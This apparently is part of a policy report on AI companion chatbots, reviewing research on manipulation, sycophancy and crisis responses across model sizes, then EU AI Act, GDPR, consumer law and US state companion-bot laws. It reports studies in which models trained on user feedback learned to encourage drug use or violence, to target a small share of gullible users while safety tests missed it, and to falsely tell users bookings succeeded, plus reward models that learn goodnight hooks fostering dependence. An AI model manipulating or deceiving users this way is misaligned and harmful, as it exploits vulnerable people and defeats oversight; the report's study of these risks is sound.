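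However, the small model's gain came from a reward model that was itself a version of GPT-4o, which is above the EU threshold. The small model wrote the replies, and the reward model chose among them. Fine-tuning on the most persuasive earlier conversations brought no significant gain. Chai's tests show that a tiny reward model can lengthen conversations, but whether one could also pick the most persuasive political argument is an open question.

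We also don't know how far these results apply to companion apps. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For instance, the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. A larger model usually knows more, which should help it in a debate about housing or immigration, but a companion character doesn't need that knowledge to sulk when the user says good night. Size therefore probably matters less for this kind of influence than for political argument, although nobody has tested that directly.

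### Ability and tendency

The same model can manipulate a lot or a little depending on its instructions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one version, it was given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In another, it was given the hidden goal but told not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards instead.

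In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use one, and 8.8% when it was not. The model's training compute was the same in both cases. A company that tells a character to be jealous or needy may therefore get manipulation from a model that rarely produces it otherwise.

More manipulative replies did not always influence people more. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On health, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that testers should measure a model's tendency to manipulate separately from its success at manipulating. Their study covers one model, so it cannot show how either varies with model size.

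### Training on user feedback

A small model can also learn to manipulate people without being asked to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle several times.

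In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model almost always gave acceptable advice at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the behaviour. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a faulty tool, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users easy to exploit. Background notes on these users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful replies. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving the other 98% sound advice. A companion app that stores personal facts could give its model the same kind of hints.

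Standard safety tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were poor at finding the problem. Scores often barely changed, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were exploitable. Remedies were unreliable too. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful replies, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. When the researchers removed conversations that another model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them.

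Similar habits appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a model far below the EU threshold can learn manipulation, though the researchers did not set out to measure whether larger models learn it faster.

The experiment's main weakness is that every user was simulated, and the researchers decided what a vulnerable user would reward. It therefore cannot show how often real companion apps learn to exploit people. But training on user feedback is realistic. Williams and colleagues cite Chai's engagement tests as an example of companies already doing it, and Chai's labels, such as whether a user wrote back, are no better than the simulated feedback at distinguishing a good reply from an exploitative one.

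### Sycophancy and size

Early research suggested that sycophancy gets worse as models grow. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred.

Newer results are mixed. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt changed a model's answers. The largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to these cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion varied widely. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that sycophancy fell as model size increased (correlation −0.96), though only among small models scoring pictures of fantasy characters.

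The closest of these studies to companion apps is *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), which had 13 models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters play different characters. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. There was no clear relationship with model size. Most models were less sycophantic in character than out of it.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it. But this tendency showed no significant trend since 2024, while the largest training runs grew roughly tenfold or more. If sycophancy rose steeply with compute, newer models should have been noticeably worse.

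They also had 1,500 people make decisions about money, public policy and other matters, with or without a chatbot's advice. Although the advice was sycophantic, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by about 0.22 standard deviations. A deliberately more sycophantic version had almost none of this effect, but it did not drive people apart. Users also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. These were practical decisions with no emotional relationship, so the findings may not hold for someone who turns to a chatbot for reassurance every night.

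### Teenagers in crisis

Companion apps and general assistants differ most in how they respond to an emergency. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues tested 15 companion apps and 10 general assistants in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025). A researcher posed as three teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one who was using drugs. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

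| Paediatricians' rating | Companion apps (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Highly empathetic | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The companion apps did worse even on empathy, which is supposed to be their strength. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* also found that companion bots did worse, though its sample was much smaller. Two companion bots endorsed a troubled teenager's harmful proposals 58% of the time, compared with 25% for eight therapy bots.

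It would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to model size, because the makers of general assistants, which usually run on larger models, also spend more on safety training and have more to lose from a scandal. All ten assistants in the paediatric study had a published policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companion apps. The apps may also instruct a model to stay in character when it should stop role-playing.

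Comparisons of models tested outside apps suggest that size helps but doesn't guarantee better responses. On questions about mental health crises, *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron, a medical model, did much better than the 8-billion version. But models tuned for mental health did worse than GPT-4o mini, a compact general model. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, gave a larger share of inappropriate replies than two compact GPT models, one of which had stronger safety training, according to its documentation.

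Very capable models still fail on questions about suicide and self-harm. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave direct answers to 30 questions about suicide 68% of the time, compared with 19% for DeepSeek V3, whose training compute was about a third of the EU threshold. Direct answers were not necessarily harmful, because some questions were riskier to answer than others. But on a separate set of questions about self-harm and suicide, DeepSeek V3 gave harmful replies 12.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 8.2%.

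Longer conversations bring out more failures. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios in which a simulated user gradually got worse. They tested four models on these scenarios, including GPT-5 and Sao10K Euryale, and judged that 37% of the replies made matters worse. The figure is rough because another language model did the judging and saw each reply without the earlier conversation.

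A bad reply in a crisis is often not manipulative. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites research in which OLMo-2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk mounted, the opposite of what clinicians recommend. Urging a user to keep talking may be manipulative if they want to go to bed, but it may be the right response if they want to die. Tests of persuasive skill do not measure whether a chatbot can tell these situations apart.

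### Small models are catching up

Small models may soon have any advantage that large models have today. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analysed the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, and found that the model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

Puri acknowledges that developers can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark without making it more useful. None of the six benchmarks measures manipulation or care for a distressed person.

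An older estimate concerns training compute instead of model size. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites research suggesting that the compute needed for a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate there would be about 4.3 halvings in three years:

10²⁵ / 2^4.3 ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would then need about one-twentieth as much. The estimate is very uncertain, and its plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months gives a reduction of between 7 and 110 times. At any rate in that range, a fixed threshold covers a shrinking share of the models that can write a convincing character.

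### How larger models could still do more harm

The best evidence that frontier models are unusually persuasive comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed political opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. The advantage came largely from speed and volume. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A character that texts like a person would therefore lose much of that advantage. The study also didn't compare frontier models with smaller ones.

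A larger model could be more manipulative over months of use because it makes better use of what it remembers. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial on companion chatbots, describes memory and emotional continuity as part of their appeal. An app can store facts about a user whatever model it runs on, but a more capable model will probably infer more from those facts and bring them up when they have more effect. The small effect of personal information in the political experiments does not rule this out. The models there knew a participant's opinions and a few details such as age and gender, whereas a companion may know about a divorce, a dead parent and the time of day when the user feels worst.

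Voice gives larger models less of an advantage than one might expect. In Brewster and colleagues' sample, five of the 15 companion apps offered voice replies, compared with one of the ten general assistants.

The number of users is the strongest reason to worry about the largest developers. In the same sample, the median general assistant had 152 million visits a month, about 85 times the median companion app's 1.8 million. Even if an average visit to the companion app were 50 times as likely to cause harm, the assistant would still cause more harm in total. But compute is only a rough guide to audience size, since even Meta has run its AI characters on a model below the EU threshold.

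## What does EU law require of an app below the threshold?

The duties that the AI Act ties to a compute threshold don't apply to a companion app on a small model, but most of the EU rules that could protect its users have no such threshold. The AI Act bans some manipulative systems of any size, and EU law on data, consumers and defective products applies whatever model an app runs on. The ban on manipulation comes closest to covering emotional dependence, but a regulator has to show significant harm to use it. The rules that are easier to enforce mostly cover other problems, such as privacy or misleading sales.

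Suppose a company with 20 employees and annual revenue of €8 million sells a romantic companion app across the EU. The app runs on a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Training the original model took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-thirteenth of the EU threshold. At each turn the fine-tuned model generates four replies, and a reward model selects the one most likely to keep the user writing. The app's romantic character remembers what users tell it and often hints at a secret when they say goodnight. The users include a lonely man of 40 and a girl of 15 who gave a false age.

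| Rule | Does it cover the example app? | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, bans on manipulation and exploitation | Yes, if significant harm is at least likely | 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, disclosure | Yes | 2 August 2026 | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for emotion recognition | Only if the app infers emotions from a voice, face or other biometric data | 2 December 2027 | National market surveillance authority |
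| AI Act, high-risk duties for medical devices | Only if the company presents the app as treatment | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes | 2018 | Data protection authorities |
| Digital Services Act | Probably not, for private chats | 2024 | National coordinators; the Commission for the largest platforms |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes | 2007 | National consumer authorities and courts |
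| New Product Liability Directive | Yes, for medically recognised injury | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | The injured person, in court |

Which authority enforces the AI Act against a chatbot depends partly on who made its model. Under the July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company or group developed both the chatbot and its model, or if the chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises Meta's AI characters. The example company downloaded its model, so a national authority supervises it. In May 2026, some member states had not yet designated their authorities.

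### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems outright. A regulator would have to establish four things about the example app:

- Technique: it influences users below the level of their awareness, or uses "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Impairment: the technique has the aim or effect of appreciably weakening a person's ability to make an informed decision.
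- Changed decision: the person does something they would not otherwise have done.
- Significant harm: the result harms that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

On the first point, the company could argue that nobody wrote the characters' hints at a secret, because the reward model learned that such hints keep people writing. The word "purposefully" gives this defence some force. But the company chose to reward such replies, and it can read what its characters say.

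It is easier to prove that the hint changed the user's decision. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a similar hint kept people in the chat longer than a neutral goodbye did. If the company has compared randomly assigned groups of its own users, as Chai did, its records would be even better evidence.

Impairment is less clear, because the 40-year-old man knows that it is late and that he is talking to software, and he stays out of curiosity. A television series that ends each episode on a cliffhanger has much the same effect, and a recital to the Act exempts common, lawful commercial practices.

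Harm is the hardest element to prove. A slightly later bedtime is not significant harm. But the same recital counts serious effects on psychological health as significant and mentions harm that accumulates over time, so a year of broken sleep that ended in depression could qualify. The regulator would then have to link the depression to the app, or show that such an outcome was reasonably likely, and it would find little support in the trials published so far. Its case would be strongest after a death, if there were a record of what the character had written.

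The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, which here would be

0.07 × €8,000,000 = €560,000

An authority can also order the app off the market, which would probably worry the company more.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, even without a manipulative technique, if this distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The 15-year-old qualifies by age. The man might qualify if he had a depressive illness serious enough to count as a disability. Ordinary loneliness, which draws many people to companion apps, may fall outside the ban. It is not on the list, and the Act's examples of a social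 situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

The regulator would also have to show that the app *exploits* the girl's age. If the character gives every user the same hint, the company can say her age has nothing to do with it. The regulator's case would be much stronger if the software had learned to treat susceptible users differently, as the model did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

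The ban does not require intent, because it covers a system's "objective, or the effect". The Future of Life Institute notes that a general assistant can therefore fall under it too. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapy chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products or steer them towards harmful behaviour. The Future of Life Institute expects the same reasoning to cover a therapy chatbot that nudges young people into harming themselves or others. The guidelines also hold providers responsible for keeping a system off the market if it is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, so excluding minors in the terms of service would be a weak defence.

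The ban on sexual images of real people, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, is much easier to enforce because a regulator does not have to prove that anyone suffered significant harm. If the example app generates pictures, the regulator need only show that it foreseeably and repeatably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, and that its safeguards are inadequate.

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

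Article 50 requires the company to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Future of Life Institute warns against assuming that a chatbot's nature is always obvious when children or other vulnerable people are likely to use it, so the exception may not cover even a product sold as an "AI girlfriend".

According to the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, a notice at the start of each conversation is one way to comply. It may not be enough in long-running use, especially for people in distress or at risk of becoming attached, who may need repeated reminders. The example app would break the rule if its character insisted that she was human. Generated text, pictures and voice messages must also carry machine-readable marks, and apps on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to add them.

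The duty to tell users they are talking to an AI is the easiest part of the AI Act to enforce, because a regulator can check compliance by opening an account. It is also the part least likely to reduce dependence. Hardly anyone mistakes ChatGPT for a person, yet OpenAI estimates that many users become attached to it.

### When a companion app is high-risk

For "high-risk" systems, the AI Act requires risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and a compliance check before sale. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and border control, but does not include companionship.

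The example app could still count as high-risk under point 1(c), which covers emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. If the company added voice calls and software that detected sadness in the man's tone, the app would be high-risk. Inferring the same sadness from his typed words normally would not make it high-risk, because the content of a message is not biometric data. This distinction makes little sense for companion apps, because users often type out how they feel.

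The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. They also kept an exception for high-risk systems already on the market by that date, which have to comply only once their design changes significantly. Companion companies replace their models often, so the exception may not last long for any one app, but the meaning of "significantly" is open to dispute.

An app can also be regulated as a medical device. Software is a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or alleviate a disease, including a mental illness, but software for "life-style and well-being purposes" is exempt. A medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale is also high-risk under the AI Act. The intended purpose is the one the company gives in its advertising as well as its instructions, so an app sold with the line "She's always there for you" would not qualify on that basis, even if most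 subscribers were depressed. Advertising that the girlfriend "helps you overcome depression" could bring the app under medical device law at once, years before the AI Act's own duties apply in August 2028.

### The Commission's review of May 2026

The European Commission has to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It published its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), on 20 May 2026. According to the report, one member state asked whether "self-help" chatbots, which offer emotional support without being sold as medical devices, should be high-risk. Several respondents to a public consultation also raised AI companions in connection with both lists.

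The Commission found that most self-help chatbots fit none of the high-risk uses unless they include emotion recognition. It thought Article 5 might already prohibit the most harmful self-help chatbots, as well as companion chatbots that manipulate users or exploit their vulnerabilities. It expected disclosure to reduce some of the risks, and noted that the Digital Services Act and data protection law offer additional protection. It proposed no amendment for either kind of chatbot, but decided to monitor both closely and collect more evidence.

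The Commission could not easily have added companion apps to the high-risk list on its own. It may add a use only if it falls within the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a new area would take legislation, and the Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028. Changing the bans in Article 5 also takes legislation. The Commission's conditions for proposing a change are that a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights without being covered by the present bans, and that other EU law leaves a gap.

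The evidence was broad but included little about companion apps. The consultation, held in June and July 2025, drew 547 responses, of which 409 came from organisations, including 150 companies and five consumer organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who left these questions blank as satisfied with the existing bans and high-risk list, so the apparent satisfaction of the rest is weak evidence of support. Most member states wanted no change, mainly because they had no experience of applying the rules.

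The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents that the OECD's AI incident monitor had collected, largely from the media, between January 2024 and May 2025. It examined about 1,100 of them in detail and judged about two thirds of those relevant to the bans. The period includes Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, but most of the public record on chatbots and suicide came later, including the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents against OpenAI, the Connecticut killing, and OpenAI's figures on suicidal users.

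The Commission also acknowledged that the database entries were short, incomplete and unverified, that many incidents happened outside Europe, and that some could not be classified. It therefore gave few exact proportions. It also gave no separate count for companions, so its decision to wait rests more on a legal judgement about the existing rules than on a measurement of harm.

### Should the existing bans be tried first?

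The Commission mainly argued that it was too early to tell whether the bans work. It wrote that a fuller evaluation would be possible only once the bans had applied for at least a year and common problems had begun to emerge. When it wrote this, the bans had already applied for more than 15 months, but nobody could yet enforce them.

Researchers at Sciences Po's law clinic, working with BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI against EU law. They found that Replika had strong guardrails but encouraged dependency, while Character.AI permitted deception and sexualised content. They think Article 5 of the AI Act is of limited use because it is uncertain which practices count as manipulative and because "significant harm" often excludes psychological harm. They want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as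 harms in themselves.

The criticism about psychological harm is slightly overstated, because the Act's recital expressly mentions psychological health. The obstacle is proving that the app caused the harm.

The AI Act recognises harm that builds up over time, but Joshua Krook argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) that it is unlikely to prevent the damage long conversations can do. A chatbot might, for example, reinforce someone's low mood over months without any single reply being manipulative. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, also considers existing EU law insufficient and looks to new consumer legislation for a remedy.

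The Commission has some reason to wait. Article 5 is broad, it applies to every model size, and one well-chosen case could settle whether dependence counts as significant harm. Anyone writing a new rule in May 2026 would have faced the same uncertainty about causes. But waiting produces evidence only if somebody enforces the bans, and for apps like the example that task falls to national authorities, some of which are barely set up. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any of them had used Article 5 against a companion app. The EU can move faster, as it did with the ban on sexual images. The Commission reported a possible gap in the rules on such images in May, and the new ban was law by July, although legislators were already amending the Act for other reasons.

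### Data protection and the Replika fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone further against a companion app than any AI regulator has. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's maker, the US company Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. According to the Sciences Po study, the Garante found that Luka had identified no legal basis for processing the data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did too little to check users' ages.

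Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis for using personal data whether or not the use is harmful, so the Garante did not have to prove that Replika had hurt anyone. The rules are stricter for data about health, sexuality or sex life, and a romantic companion app collects all of these. The example company would probably need explicit consent to store the man's sexual fantasies, and it would be in serious legal difficulty over the girl's data because it never checked her age.

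Data protection authorities can also impose larger fines on a small firm. The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is *higher*, regardless of the firm's size. Any fine must be proportionate, but in theory the example company could be fined far more for mishandling the man's data than the €560,000 it risks for illegally manipulating him.

But data law addresses dependence only indirectly. Luka could have fixed every fault the Garante listed without making its characters any less clingy. Someone in love with a character will probably tick the consent box, and BEUC's partners consider consent a doubtful safeguard when the person giving it is vulnerable.

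### Platforms and consumers

Most of the Digital Services Act's duties relevant to addictive apps apply only to "online platforms", meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public. An app that offers only private conversations with a software character probably doesn't qualify. An app where people publish characters for others to use, such as Character.AI or Chai, is more likely to count as a platform, at least for that part of the service.

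*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that platforms open to minors must take proportionate measures to protect their privacy, safety and security. Small firms are exempt, including the example company, which has 20 employees and €8 million in revenue. The European Commission's guidelines on this duty include safeguards for certain AI features (European Commission, 2026). Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks to minors. The Commission used this part of the law when it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications were addictive. A chatbot built into such a platform could face similar scrutiny, but the example app could not.

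Consumer law has no such gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids practices that mislead or pressure people into a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made, and Commission guidance from 2021 extends the term to the decision to keep using a service. The hint at a secret could therefore be unfair even if it harmed nobody's health. Many of the misleading screens that Rauh and colleagues recorded in five companion apps look like ordinary consumer law cases. National authorities enforce their own country's version of the directive. BEUC's partners consider the directive outdated for digital products.

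### Compensation for injury

The 2024 Product Liability Directive lets injured users claim compensation themselves. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The man could therefore claim for a depressive illness that a doctor had diagnosed, but not for feeling lonelier or regretting evenings he didn't spend with friends.

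He would have to prove that the app was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was negligent. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This partly meets the request by BEUC's partners for a lighter burden of proof and compensation for psychological damage.

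The company could not avoid liability by blaming the model it downloaded, since the maker of a finished product is responsible for its components. An app on sale before the start date would stay under the old 1985 directive, which was unclear about software, until an update substantially changed the app.

### Two proposals that could change the position

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two laws that would deal more directly with addictive or dependency-forming design. Neither can take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree to it.

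The first, from 17 September, is the KIDS Act, which the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents as protection for minors against risky digital services and AI systems. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), Article 14 would require AI companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It has no compute threshold, and it would cover the 15-year-old's use of ChatGPT as well as the example app. The AI Act's supervisors would enforce these duties. The duties would apply unless the company had established that a user was over 18, and they would not protect the man of 40.

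Providers would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, but small firms would be exempt from the monitoring. The exemption is odd because monitoring is more likely than a pre-release assessment to detect dependence. By default, chatbots also could not use what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Roeingh points out that memory deepens attachment but also protects users, since a chatbot with no record of last night's conversation about suicide may miss the danger today. Article 14 does not expressly mention how a model is trained, although training can produce the dependency-forming behaviour. The example company could keep its reward model if it stopped the model from favouring replies that foster dependency.

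Some members of the European Parliament also want an age limit. The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* describes a proposed minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent. The Commission's proposal would limit account creation by age only on social networks and video platforms.

The other proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November, would protect adults too. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would replace the 2005 directive with a single EU-wide regulation and add nearly twenty specific obligations. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that users would be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, and that critics find the proposal too weak. It is hard to say what the switch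 would turn off in a companion app, because notifications and daily rewards are separate features but the character's reluctance to say goodnight is part of how she talks.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the Act's text but leave open whether it would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

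## What do US states and other countries require of companion apps?

The EU's rules on dependency-forming chatbots are still proposals, but at least twelve US states already have laws written for companion chatbots. These laws define the product by how it behaves, so the same duties apply whether its model took 10²² or 10²⁶ FLOP to train. California and New York, whose frontier AI laws start at 10²⁶ operations, have each passed two companion chatbot laws. The state companion laws protect children much better than adults, and they work only if there is a company the state can hold responsible.

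### California's first companion law

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. Its official text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition includes being able to keep up a relationship over several conversations. It doesn't require the system to be sold as a friend, so a general assistant that remembers its users can qualify. The law exempts simple voice-operated speakers, video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or sex, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

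A company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing replies that encourage suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must also state that the chatbot is not human.

When the company *knows* a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. In the earlier example, a 15-year-old girl uses a small company's romantic app. She gave a false age, so the company can say it did not know she was a minor, and she gets no reminders.

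Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Families can therefore go to court without relying on a regulator. But the law doesn't forbid a character from hinting at a secret when the man says goodnight, so he could become badly dependent on an app that fully complies with it.

### What the twelve state laws have in common

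Twelve states had passed companion bot laws by September 2026, according to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Ten add duties towards minors, which usually include blocking sexual content, giving parents some controls, and preventing the chatbot from rewarding long use or discouraging children from asking adults for help. Several also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

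The laws differ most in what a company must do after the first referral. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number, Oregon requires further intervention based on clinical expertise. Colorado and Georgia also require some form of escalation. One referral may not be enough. Adam Raine died even though, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to help.

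### Connecticut and the test of what a bot is capable of

An earlier version of Connecticut's bill was much stricter than the law that passed. According to an official summary (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), it would have banned offering minors a companion that is "capable of" acts such as encouraging self-harm. Tobey and colleagues describe the law in similar terms, as a ban that applies if such behaviour is reasonably foreseeable. But the enacted text, *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), allows a company to offer a companion to minors if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviour.

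A strict test of capability would come close to banning companions for minors, because almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if a user pushes hard enough. Under the enacted rule, a company can comply even if its chatbot sometimes produces harmful replies. How strict the rule is depends on what counts as "industry standards." If a court looked at common practice, it would find that all five commercial companion apps tested by De Freitas and colleagues sometimes used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye.

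Connecticut's list of forbidden techniques still comes closest to covering those tested in that experiment. The company must prevent the chatbot from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account. It must also prevent excessive praise, imitation of a romantic relationship, and requests for money to keep the relationship going. The list omits hinting at a secret, the technique that kept people in the chat longest, so a prosecutor would have to argue that such a hint is a statement "designed to discourage" the user from taking a break.

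The law covers these techniques only if someone intended them to prolong the conversation. If they emerged from training with a reward model, the company could deny that intention, much as it could under the EU's ban on manipulation. A separate clause partly closes this gap by forbidding engagement optimisation that disregards the other rules for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the clause may cover more than the listed replies, but that the law doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence".

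### California's risk assessments and time limits

California considered a capability test too. A 2025 bill, AB 1064, would have kept minors away from chatbots foreseeably capable of harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children, but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected. Parts of that proposal went into SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026.

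The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot before releasing it. The duty starts on 1 July 2027. The company must summarise how it tested for each "covered harm", explain its methods, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. Covered harms include physical and financial harm, serious intrusions on privacy, unlawful discrimination, and severe psychological harm that was foreseeable for "a reasonable child".

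The reference to a "reasonable child" could exclude the children most at risk. If a chatbot learned to exploit only its most susceptible users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did, a company could report that the chatbot does no severe harm to a reasonable child.

The timing of the assessment also makes dependence hard to detect, because dependence takes weeks to develop. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version of the bill would have required companies to consider data from actual use. The final text does not. It does require a new assessment after an update that "materially changes" the chatbot, so a company that replaces its models as fast as Chai does could need new assessments often. But one assessment may cover a set of comparable chatbots, so Chai could probably assess many of those models together.

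The default settings are more likely to make a difference, because they limit exposure whatever the model writes. For a child, the app has to:

- stop after one hour of continuous use
- allow no more than two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots
- send no push notifications
- carry no memory from one conversation to the next, with exceptions for safety and some looser rules from age 16

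Only a parent can change these settings. A child who reaches the limit can still open another company's app, since each company counts only the use of its own chatbots.

The company must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include expressing romantic interest in the child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child disproportionately, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. When it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records should make claims easier to prove in future lawsuits. The company does not have to report the death to the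 state, whereas a signatory of the EU code would.

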